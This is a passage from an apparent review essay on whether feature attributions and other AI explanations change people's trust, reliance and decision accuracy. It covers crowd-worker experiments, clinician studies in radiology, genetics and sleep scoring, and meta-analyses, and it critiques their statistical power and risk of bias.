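The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for these effects on trust. With about 75 people per version, effects of 0.2 or 0.3 would not normally produce p-values that small. The calculation probably counted each person's seven answers as separate observations, which overstates the certainty. The effect of the fairer model is large enough that it would probably remain statistically significant with one score per person.

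That experiment is the most important one for judging whether the loss of trust was justified. People trusted the fairer model more, whereas explanations that merely made people suspicious of computers would have lowered trust in both models equally. The snow-detector experiment did not allow this comparison, because students never saw a reliable classifier. The three loan experiments also give reason for caution, because a developer could win back the lost trust by cluttering the display instead of fixing the model.

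The trust results are harder to interpret because the fairer model was slightly less accurate, at 79.0% compared with 81.4%, and one of the trust questions was whether the model was accurate. Someone who cared only about accuracy should have trusted the unfair model a little more. Some participants also called the fairer model discriminatory simply because sex and age were on its list of inputs, which shows that an attribution display can lower trust for a poor reason.

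People also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one. The combined effect (d = 1.26) was larger than that of any change to the display or the model.

Kaufman and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results cannot show whether attributions lower trust compared with a black box. Trust rose, as it should, when the model became fairer. But participants did not make decisions with the model's help, so we don't know whether they would have become better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

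### Low trust and good answers

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared participants' stated trust with their performance. Each of the 136 participants read eight short passages, each with a question and an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong, but participants did not know how many to expect. They were split into nine groups of about 15. Some groups saw saliency maps that highlighted the 15 highest-scoring words in the passage. Others saw words highlighted by a person, a highlight on only the AI's answer, a written explanation, or no explanation.

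The table covers the five groups that judged the same set of questions, with or without highlighting.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| No highlighting | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Words highlighted by a person | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| The AI's answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |

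Integrated gradients had the lowest average ratings for trust, satisfaction, helpfulness and quality, yet the people who saw its maps made the most correct judgments. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful maps prompted people to check the passage more carefully, and these people did take longer than those who saw the human highlights. But the differences in performance and trust among the highlighting groups were not significant, and people without highlighting did almost as well.

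The evidence that trust and performance diverged is stronger across individuals. The correlation between the two was −0.38 (p < 0.001), so people who trusted the AI more tended to make fewer correct judgments. This is partly because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so someone who accepted them all would have scored 50%. Participants accepted 95% of the correct answers, so their scores depended mainly on how many wrong answers they caught, and on average they caught only 52%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, accepting every answer would have been a good strategy, and people who trusted it less might have scored lower.

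Participants' good performance may also have lowered their trust in the AI. They filled in the trust questionnaire after all eight questions, so anyone who had noticed the AI make four mistakes had good reason to rate it poorly.

In the groups with written explanations, people trusted the AI significantly more when they saw a sentence copied from the passage than when they saw an explanation from ChatGPT. Each group made 81 correct judgments out of 120, so here, too, trust ratings did not match how much the explanations helped.

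Pafla and colleagues also think that people judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the words they would have chosen themselves, and they admit they did this when inspecting their own maps. Participants rated the human highlights better than integrated gradients only when the AI's answer was correct. This result fits their idea, although the experiment did not ask people in advance which words they expected to see.

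### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in more than their explanations. The table leaves out the bar-exam study, which did not test attributions.

| Task | How good the model was | Measure of trust or reliance | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subleases | No correct answer | 12-item questionnaire and weight of advice | 107 to 143 |
| Houses | Explained 77% of the variation in price | Choosing the AI over oneself | About 59 |
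| Loan approvals | Right about 5 of 8 | Agreement with the AI | 48 |
| Cars | Right about half | Questions about competence, and switched answers | 98 and 102 |
| Unfair loan model | 81.4% accurate | Five questions about trust | About 75 |
| Reading questions | Right about half | Questionnaire and correct judgments | About 15 |

As the dog-breed experiment suggested, explanations that make people agree with a model help only if the model is usually right. Suppose attributions make people agree with a model in an extra 10 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions, whether or not it is right. If $p$ is the share of its predictions that are right, the change in the number of correct decisions is

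$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p - 1)$$

People make 9 more correct decisions when the model is right 95% of the time and 2.5 more when it is right 62.5% of the time, as in the loan approvals. When the model is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

Feedback may matter too, as the apartment-price experiments hinted. Participants in the house-price experiment learned the true price 40 times before they chose between the AI and themselves, while those in the car-price experiment never learned whether the AI was right. But people in the sublease experiment never saw outcomes either, and explanations did not raise their trust. To find out whether feedback matters, researchers would have to vary both feedback and explanations in the same experiment.

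Trust has several parts, so the wording of the questions matters. In the car-price experiment, people rated statements such as "The AI is competent in providing car price estimations." Kaufman and colleagues asked how far people would trust a model to decide on a loan for them. A SHAP chart that shows a model relying on sex might lower people's trust in it to make that decision without changing their ratings of its competence.

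A single overall score can also hide differences between groups. The sublease questionnaire contained seven statements of trust and five of distrust. On average, people shown feature importance agreed less with both sets than people shown no explanation (4.82 compared with 5.11 for trust, and 2.88 compared with 3.12 for distrust). These differences nearly cancel in the overall score. However, agreement did not differ significantly among the three groups for either set (p = 0.08 for trust and 0.36 for distrust).

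### What a null result can rule out

Röber and colleagues overstate their result when they write that people with SHAP scores were "equally likely to rely on the AI" as people without explanations. They found no significant difference between the two groups, which means that their data is compatible with no effect. Such data is usually compatible with a range of other effects too.

The size of the groups determines how wide the range is. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$:

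$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting a small effect of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, which none of these experiments had. With 15 people per group, as in the reading experiment, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 1.0 or more, which is larger than almost any effect an explanation is likely to have. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect or rule out small effects.

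A confidence interval is more informative than saying only that a result was not significant. In the reading experiment, people who saw integrated gradients made 1.7 percentage points more correct judgments than people who saw no highlighting. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 8 points worse to 12 points better, so the highlighting could be very useful or quite harmful.

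The sublease experiment gives a more informative null result. On a seven-point scale, overall trust was 0.06 points lower with feature importance than without an explanation, with a 95% interval of about −0.27 to +0.15 calculated from the reported averages and spreads. This is good evidence that the explanations did not raise stated trust by half a point in that task, though a much smaller rise or a modest fall is still possible.

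Effects on performance may be even smaller. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding explanations to an AI's advice changed performance by about 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would require about 3,300 people in each of two groups, roughly three times as many in total as took part in all seven of these experiments.

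## Studies of clinicians and other professionals

Doctors, nurses and other professionals might use attributions better than crowd workers do. A radiologist who sees a heatmap over a chest X-ray can tell whether the bright area is a likely place for disease. But professionals have stronger expectations about which inputs a model should use, so they may be quicker to believe a map that matches those expectations.

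Most of the research comes from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, 37 of which used feature attributions. The most informative experiments compare clinicians who see only the AI's prediction with clinicians who also see an attribution, because otherwise the benefit of the prediction can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

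### The same prediction with and without a saliency map

Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons first worked alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw the prediction with a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the map were wrong.

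If every surgeon graded every scan, there were 875 readings. Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points with the map, or about 7 readings, and some of that gain might have come from looking at the scan a third time. The prediction improved accuracy by 5.2 points, or about 45 readings.

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) showed 31 medical geneticists photographs of 18 children's faces and asked them to choose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected" for each. The geneticists then saw each face again with the AI's predicted probabilities and could change their answer. At this stage, 13 of them, chosen at random, also saw a DeepLIFT saliency map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. Both groups saw each face twice. The researchers picked photographs so that the AI was right about 12 of the 18.

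| Change after seeing the AI's output | Prediction only | Prediction and attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Over 18 faces, the average geneticist gained one correct diagnosis from the AI's prediction alone and about half of one from the prediction with attributions. The difference is too small to mean much with groups of this size. Wrong predictions had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in both groups, even though most of these specialists had more than ten years of clinical experience. The attributions did almost nothing to reduce this loss.

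The changes in confidence, measured on a five-point scale, are more encouraging. Geneticists who saw attributions became more confident when the AI was right and less confident when it was wrong, and both changes were larger than in the other group. Sümer and colleagues think the attributions may have made people more critical of wrong predictions, but caution that the uncertainty is large. The geneticists who saw attributions still adopted about as many of the AI's mistakes as the other group did.

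One photograph showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave 22q11.2 deletion syndrome a probability of 89.5%. The attribution map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team suggested that many clinicians don't know this, so the highlight may have distracted them or made them doubt the correct diagnosis. For this photograph, accuracy fell further in the group that saw attributions than in the group that didn't, although the group that saw them was less confident in the wrong answer.

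The geneticists did not find the attributions very useful. On a scale from −2 to +2, those who saw them rated the saliency maps −0.44 and the face-region scores −0.55 for usefulness, compared with +0.54 for the predicted probabilities. In written comments, 3 of 11 people in this group called the tools helpful, compared with 9 of 13 in the prediction-only group.

Higher usefulness ratings for the maps were associated with slightly more improvement (a correlation of 0.15). This does not show that the maps caused the improvement, because a geneticist who had just switched to a diagnosis that felt right may have rated the map higher for that reason. The calculation also treated about 230 ratings from 13 people as independent, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is.

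Other experiments in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had similar results. Natali and colleagues (2023) found that adding saliency maps to AI predictions did not make 16 orthopedic specialists more accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed help with breast cancer diagnosis, including maps of the tumor's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed displays than with the simplest AI display, and they did not trust the AI more.

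The largest experiment the reviewers found, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), covered 2,760 mammogram decisions by 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers reduced the radiologists' overreliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result applies to how the information was displayed, not to any attribution method. In an eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues (2024) found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

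### Radiographers with an unreliable AI

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied the effects of an AI that was often wrong. They recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays. The AI assessed X-rays of arms and hands for abnormalities and was right about only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

Each participant received three randomly assigned examinations, each with two or more images. For every image, they said whether it showed an abnormality, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and answered again. After the last image, they saw the AI's diagnosis of the whole examination, with its confidence, and gave a final answer. The table shows their average accuracy.

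| Group and type of examination | Before any AI output | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, abnormality present | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified, abnormality present | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| Students, no abnormality | 39.9% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Qualified, no abnormality | 49.2% | 52.2% | 49.9% |

On abnormal X-rays, accuracy fell after people saw the heatmap (p = 0.015 for the two groups together), mostly among students. Accuracy on normal X-rays rose slightly. The heatmap may therefore have made people more inclined to call an X-ray normal, in addition to any confusion it caused.

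The last column does not show that a plain diagnosis works better than a heatmap. The first two answers were about single images, while the final one was about the whole examination, and a fracture may be visible from only one angle. Participants also always saw the heatmap first, and nobody went through the same steps without AI.

Stated trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. This was a sensible reaction to an AI that was wrong almost half the time. Participants never learned the correct answers, so they must have noticed that the AI often disagreed with their own readings of the X-rays. Yet when the AI was wrong, its output still lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3.

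Experience therefore seems to have helped somewhat. Students also said more often that the heatmap had changed their mind (23.5%, compared with 14.3%). However, both groups' initial accuracy was close to chance, perhaps because conditions were poor. Most took part on a phone or a home computer, and only 3 of the 94 used a proper diagnostic screen. The study is better evidence about how people react to a doubtful AI than about how accurate they would be in a hospital.

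### Sleep scorers who preferred the explained AI

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in conditions closer to ordinary work. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. They worked without AI, with an AI that suggested marks, and with the same AI plus explanations. The explanations were DeepLIFT scores for each signal, the AI's confidence from moment to moment and the threshold it used. Sometimes the scorers had the AI from the start, and sometimes they used it to check marks they had already made.

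| | Working alone | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 10 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 10 | | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Ease of checking the AI, from 1 to 10 | | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Typical time with AI from the start | | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Typical time with AI as a check | | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |

The scorers rated their trust in the AI with explanations slightly higher than their confidence in their own manual work. One said scoring went much faster with explanations, but typical times were about twice as long.

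The AI's effect on the scorers' accuracy depends on what counts as a correct mark. Kraft and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding real arousals and avoiding false ones. They first compared the scorers with a consensus built from several experts' marks made without AI. The average F1 was 0.57 with and without the AI's help. The scorers found more of the real arousals with the AI (84% instead of 69%), but a smaller share of their marks was correct (44% instead of 51%).

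They also compared the scorers with the hospital's own marks, which had been used to train the AI. The scorers' average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56, while the AI alone scored 0.70. The AI had pulled people toward the style of scoring it had learned. That is useful if a clinic wants everyone to score in that style, but it does not mean that the scorers became better at recognizing arousals.

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by 18% on average, and by 30% when scorers used the AI as a check. They measured performance as each scorer's F1 divided by the AI's F1 on the same recording. This adjustment matters because each condition used a different recording.

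| Condition | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Scorers' score divided by AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, no explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Check, explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start, no explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Before division by the AI's score, the average was about 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without. When scorers had the AI from the start, they did worse with explanations than without. Most of the reported advantage comes from the AI doing badly on the two recordings that the researchers assigned to the explained conditions. Dividing by the AI's score would be fair if recordings that are hard for the AI were equally hard for people, but they may not be. All eight scorers used the same recording in each condition, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recording.

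One scorer trusted the AI more than its accuracy justified, believing it had marked 95% of arousals correctly. By the standard used to train the AI, between 60% and 73% of its marks on the four recordings were correct. This scorer accepted most of the suggestions and made more false marks than any other scorer. In one session, the scorer looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes.

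The attributions did teach some scorers something about the model. Professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves, but the DeepLIFT scores were highest for breathing and pulse. One participant remarked that the AI used very different data from what a human scorer normally uses, and another suggested that it should give more priority to brain waves. However, the researchers had used random noise as the DeepLIFT baseline and acknowledged that this could distort the scores for some signals. They saw this as a chance to test whether scorers would notice unfaithful explanations. All eight scorers said they completely understood the explanations, and they rated them 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility.

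### What clinicians say about explanations

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared feature attributions from integrated gradients, counterfactuals, and if-then rules as explanations for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians saw all three types of explanation for five realistic but artificial patients.

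Participants rated how much they agreed, on a scale from −2 to +2, that an explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also got the highest ratings for helping people understand the model. When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end, attributions still got the highest trust ratings, but the differences were no longer significant (p = 0.059).

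The study's one measure of behavior was how much participants changed their ranking of the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk. They changed an average of 0.81 places after seeing attributions, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals. This task favors attributions, because their scores already rank the features. The attribution display also showed its own top five features plus any others that appeared in the other two explanations.

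These results don't show whether attributions helped clinicians decide when to believe the model. The researchers chose five patients who all looked high-risk, and the model flagged all five, so participants never saw a false alarm. The study also had no group without explanations. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers make attributions the main type of explanation in clinical systems, but their data support this only as a description of what clinicians prefer.

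In the same study, physicians rated explanations as more important after using them than before, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so knowing why a model raised an alarm may not affect what they do next. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable figure in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*. Their system detects irregular heartbeats and uses a language model to turn its SHAP scores into a written report. Eleven of 12 practicing cardiologists said the explanations increased their trust in the system. Even if they were a random sample of cardiologists, the true share could be anywhere from about 65% to 98%. They may also have been responding to the fluent writing rather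 than the underlying SHAP scores.

### Explanations in working hospitals

Few researchers have studied explanations with real patients. Ud Din and colleagues classified 4 of the 51 studies they reviewed as tests in clinical use, and two of these had opposite results. In one, Carlile and colleagues (2020) added an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps to an emergency department's software during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the review, the AI was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. In the other, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better diagnoses at three medical centers that used an AI with heatmaps to grade narrowed arteries in the neck.

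As the review describes them, both results concern the AI and its heatmap together. Physicians who ignore a prediction will probably ignore its heatmap too, and those who benefit from the prediction would probably have done so without the heatmap.

### What the reviews found

Ud Din and colleagues counted how often explanations had a positive effect in studies that measured an outcome directly. Their count covers all types of explanation.

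| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 76% |
| Clinicians trust the AI | 33 | 73% |
| Clinicians find the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 91% |
| Clinicians make better decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Clinicians avoid following wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

The 68% figure probably overstates how often the explanation itself helped. The reviewers count the neurosurgeon experiment as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from the prediction. Other studies may be in the count for the same reason.

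The more rigorous studies are less favorable to attributions. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Four of these tested neurosurgeons, geneticists, breast cancer diagnosis and emergency-department care, and none found that attributions improved clinicians' decisions. The reviewers conclude that attributions can improve how clinicians see an AI but rarely improve their diagnoses.

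The review is also not fully reliable in its account of favorable results. It describes the geneticists as highly satisfied with the saliency maps, but Sümer and colleagues reported negative average ratings. In a study of prostate scans by Gulum and colleagues (2024), ten radiologists also gave attribution maps poor ratings for trust and understanding, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places.

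The reviewers also think that example-based explanations work better than attributions, but their strongest evidence does not come from clinicians. In an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022), 118 people preferred counterfactual images to maps from LIME and relevance propagation. The reviewers count these participants in their total of 861 clinicians, although they also note that the participants were not medical experts. The example-based studies that did involve clinicians were small. In one, by Cabitza and colleagues (2024), 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases.

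According to Kraft and colleagues, an earlier review by Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians' trust often rises when explanations are clear and clinically relevant, especially when they agree with medical intuition, and may fall when they are ambiguous or too technical. This fits the opposite reactions of the sleep scorers and the prostate radiologists. It is also a reason for caution, because if a model detects pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a map that wrongly highlights the lungs would be more convincing than one that correctly highlights the label.

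Kraft and colleagues also mention research more favorable to explanations. Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples, the opposite of what Ud Din and colleagues would predict. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and that experts did not benefit significantly. In the study of radiographers, however, heatmaps harmed students most. The Grad-CAM maps in that study came from a much worse AI than most hospitals would buy, which may explain the difference.

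### Why ratings and test results differ

Missing comparison groups are probably the main reason that so many studies look favorable. If clinicians see an AI only with its explanations and then rate the whole system, they may rate the explanations highly because the predictions were good. Of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 20 asked clinicians to evaluate explanations without any formal comparison. Questions can add to the problem by asking whether an explanation "increased" trust, because people then have to guess how much they would have trusted the model without it.

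Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output.

The median study in the review had ten participants, and 65% had ten or fewer. With so few people, one or two enthusiasts can change the average, and a small study is more likely to attract attention if its result is impressive. Small panels can also make real benefits hard to detect. The results from the 31 geneticists are compatible with either a modest benefit or modest harm from attributions.

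Developers often evaluate their own systems. They choose the cases, write the questions and may know the participants, who may not want to disappoint them. Khalid and colleagues tested their own system with the cardiologists, and Kraft and colleagues tested theirs with the sleep scorers. Kraft and colleagues also report that a significant number of experts refused to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or did not want to reveal their expertise. The eight who agreed were probably friendlier to AI than those who refused. Developers do sometimes report unfavorable results, as Sümer and colleagues did when they published the geneticists' complaints after testing their own facial tool.

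Stated trust and reliance can also differ even when the research is sound. Kraft and colleagues cite Gaube and colleagues (2021), in which clinicians said they were skeptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. The radiographers behaved similarly. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations prevent mistakes therefore has to test clinicians on cases that the AI gets wrong. Only six studies in the review directly measured anything like this.

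### Why clinicians' opinions still matter

Clinicians' opinions affect whether a system is used. The AI's prediction improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. If surgeons refused to use such an AI without a saliency map, including one could lead to better diagnoses, even though the map added almost nothing to accuracy in the experiment. Seven of the eight sleep scorers said they would use the system with explanations as it was or with minor changes.

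Rainey and colleagues ask whether clinicians can be expected to take responsibility for a result if they do not fully understand how the AI reached it. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis to a patient or a court may reasonably want to see what the model relied on, even if seeing it would not have changed the diagnosis, and accuracy tests do not measure this benefit.

But these arguments depend on the AI being accurate and the attribution being faithful. If explanations persuade a hospital to adopt an AI like the one in the radiography study, its mistakes will affect more patients. A doctor who relies on an unfaithful attribution may also give the patient a false account of the AI's reasoning. The claim that explanations increase adoption is still mostly an assumption, because these studies asked clinicians whether they would use a system but did not track whether explanations led more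 of them to use it.

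## What meta-analyses find when the studies are pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. This helps research on explanations because most experiments are too small to detect a modest effect on their own.

Researchers first put the results on a common scale, usually Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. They then calculate a weighted average:

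$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the result of comparison $i$, $v_i$ is its uncertainty due to the limited number of participants, and $\tau^2$ measures how much the true effect varies across comparisons. Larger studies have a smaller $v_i$, so they get more weight.

Heterogeneity is variation among study results beyond what chance would produce. Researchers often report it as $I^2$, the share of the total variation that chance does not explain. An $I^2$ of 50% means that about half of the variation probably comes from real differences between the studies, such as different tasks or kinds of explanation.

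Risk of bias is the risk that a study's design or reporting distorted its result. For example, the researchers may not have assigned people to groups at random, or may have reported only the outcomes that looked good. Pooling does not remove these distortions, so if most of the studies overestimate a benefit, their average will too.

### Explainability and trust

A meta-analysis of 90 studies found a statistically significant, moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI systems are and how much people trust them. This counts against the claim that explanations do not increase trust. However, the meta-analysis covers explainability in general, so it does not show how SHAP charts or saliency maps affect trust.

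A correlation is also weaker evidence of cause than a randomized experiment. People who like a system may rate it as both understandable and trustworthy, even if its explanations had no effect on them. In the car-price experiment, for example, trust was linked to how transparent the AI seemed, but not significantly to whether people had seen SHAP scores.

"Trust" can mean either stated trust or reliance, so the correlation does not show whether people follow a model more, or whether they follow it only when it is right. The meta-analyses of task performance provide better evidence on the second question because they count correct decisions.

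### What explanations add to a prediction

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) used 14 articles, and a larger version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), used 27. The larger version compared AI with explanations to no AI among 4,589 participants, and to AI predictions alone among 7,706.

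The table gives the average effect on the accuracy of people's decisions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Meta-analysis | Explained AI compared with no AI | Explained AI compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

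In several of these experiments, accuracy has a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points. If loan officers' accuracy varied that much, an effect of 0.52 would mean about five more correct decisions per 100 applications, and an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more. Most of the benefit of AI with explanations therefore seems to come from the prediction.

The estimated effect of explanations barely changed as researchers added studies. It became statistically significant in 2026 because the interval narrowed. But the three analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent.

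The meta-analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as one, and it was the only explanation tested in 2 of their 11 comparisons with unexplained AI. In Haag's 2026 analysis, some of the groups classed as having no explanation saw a confidence score.

The benefit of AI assistance varied much more than the benefit of adding explanations. In the 2022 analysis, AI with explanations improved accuracy over no AI by 0.72 on tasks with text, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, but by 0.01 on tasks with tabular data, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Because the comparison is with no AI, these figures are not evidence that explanations work better for text.

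All three analyses cover only classification tasks, in which each answer is right or wrong, so they leave out experiments in which people estimated prices. They also exclude studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as the neurosurgeons did, because people may improve with practice.

Haag also excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output, or saw explanations only before or after the task. The wolf and husky experiment, in which attributions helped most, would be excluded on both grounds. The small average therefore measures how much explanations help people make decisions when shown during the task, not how much people can learn about a model from them.

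### Larger benefits in weaker studies

For the 2026 analysis, Haag rated the risk of bias with a standard tool for randomized trials. The tool covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the planned procedure, whether data were missing, how they measured the outcome and whether they reported results selectively. Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk. The most common problem was that researchers gave too little detail about how they assigned people to groups.

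Compared with AI alone, explanations improved performance by 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. The differences among the three groups were statistically significant (p = 0.02). The low-risk result was not significantly different from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.14).

Excluding the high-risk studies lowered the overall estimate only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15), but the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Both estimates are compatible with a benefit anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.15.

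It is less clear that the benefit rises steadily with the risk of bias. In Haag's 2024 analysis, the estimates were 0.07 for low-risk studies, −0.02 for those with some concerns and 0.38 for high-risk ones. In both versions, a few of the weakest studies reported much larger gains than the rest. The review of medical imaging likewise found that its more rigorous studies were less favorable to attributions.

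The pattern did not appear when Haag compared explained AI with no AI. There, low-risk studies reported a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although the difference was not significant. The benefit of an accurate prediction may be large enough to show up in both good and mediocre studies, while flaws in a study can more easily distort the very small benefit of explanations.

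A low rating does not rule out selective reporting. Haag departed from the standard tool and gave a low rating to studies whose only shortcoming was not having a published plan, because many fields do not expect one. Without such a plan, readers cannot check whether researchers tried several analyses and chose the most favorable. A statistical test showed no sign that unfavorable studies had gone unpublished, but such tests can miss the problem.

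### Attributions compared with other explanations

The 2026 analysis gives separate estimates for feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. This table shows them beside the 2024 estimates. All figures compare explained AI with AI alone.

| Type of explanation | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |
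| Examples | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |

Feature attributions had the lowest estimate in 2024 and the highest in 2026, when they were the only type with a statistically significant benefit. But the differences among the three types were not significant in either year (p = 0.42 and p = 0.49), so it doesn't follow that only feature attributions work. They also had the narrowest interval, which makes a small benefit easier to detect.

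These results do not prove that all types of explanation work equally well either. The 2026 interval for counterfactuals runs from a modest harm to a modest benefit, and the categories are broad. The feature-attribution category includes displays of which features matter to the model as a whole, and the counterfactual category includes if-then rules.

Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than the type of explanation. If so, the same display could help with one task and hinder another. This idea is consistent with the finding that saliency maps helped people with wolves but not with foxes. However, the meta-analysis did not test it, because Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task.

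People do not reliably prefer the type of explanation that will help them. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which people judged whether meals were high in fat. Examples helped them recognize the AI's mistakes, but they preferred and trusted rule-based explanations.

### How a positive average fits with many null results

Suppose 50 banks each run the same experiment. In each bank, 100 loan officers see a model's predictions and another 100 see the predictions with SHAP charts. The charts have a true effect of 0.09 everywhere. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result from the truth, is about

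$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

A bank needs an observed difference of about 0.28 (1.96 × 0.14) for statistical significance, which is three times the true effect, so only about 5 of the 50 banks would find one. The other 45 would report no significant difference, and someone who just counted the results would probably conclude that SHAP charts do not work.

Pooling the 50 experiments reduces the standard error to 0.14 / √50, or 0.02. If the average comes out at 0.09, its 95% confidence interval is 0.05 to 0.13, which excludes zero. The null results and the positive average are both correct, because each bank alone had too few officers to detect an effect this small.

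The real experiments differ because the true effect does not seem to be the same everywhere. In the 11 comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the effect of adding explanations to AI ranged from −0.55 to 1.36. Nine of the 11 intervals included zero. The two exceptions pointed in opposite directions:

- If-then rules made people less accurate at predicting whether defendants would reoffend (−0.55).
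- Examples made people more accurate at choosing insulin doses (1.36), but only 15 people saw the examples.

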